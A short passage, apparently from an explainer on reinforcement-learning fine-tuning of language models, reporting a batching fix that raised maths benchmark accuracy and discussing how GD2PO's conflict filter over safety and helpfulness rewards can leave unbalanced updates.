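If this explanation is right, training should improve when good and bad responses to the same prompt enter the same update. The researchers therefore kept each prompt's responses together and balanced the number of good and bad ones in each batch. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for one model, whose training had collapsed without these changes, and by 4.2 and 1.7 points for two others. The experiments used only maths problems with a single pass-or-fail reward, so they don't show how the effect works with several reward terms.

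Filtering out conflicts may have a side effect. Suppose four responses score (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on safety and helpfulness. GD2PO's hard filter keeps only the first, because each of the others is above average on one reward and below average on the other. This leaves no negative update from the prompt to offset the positive one, so training reinforces everything in the first response, including its stock phrases. GD2PO also gives less weight to prompts with many conflicts, which makes this update smaller but doesn't restore the comparison with the other three responses.
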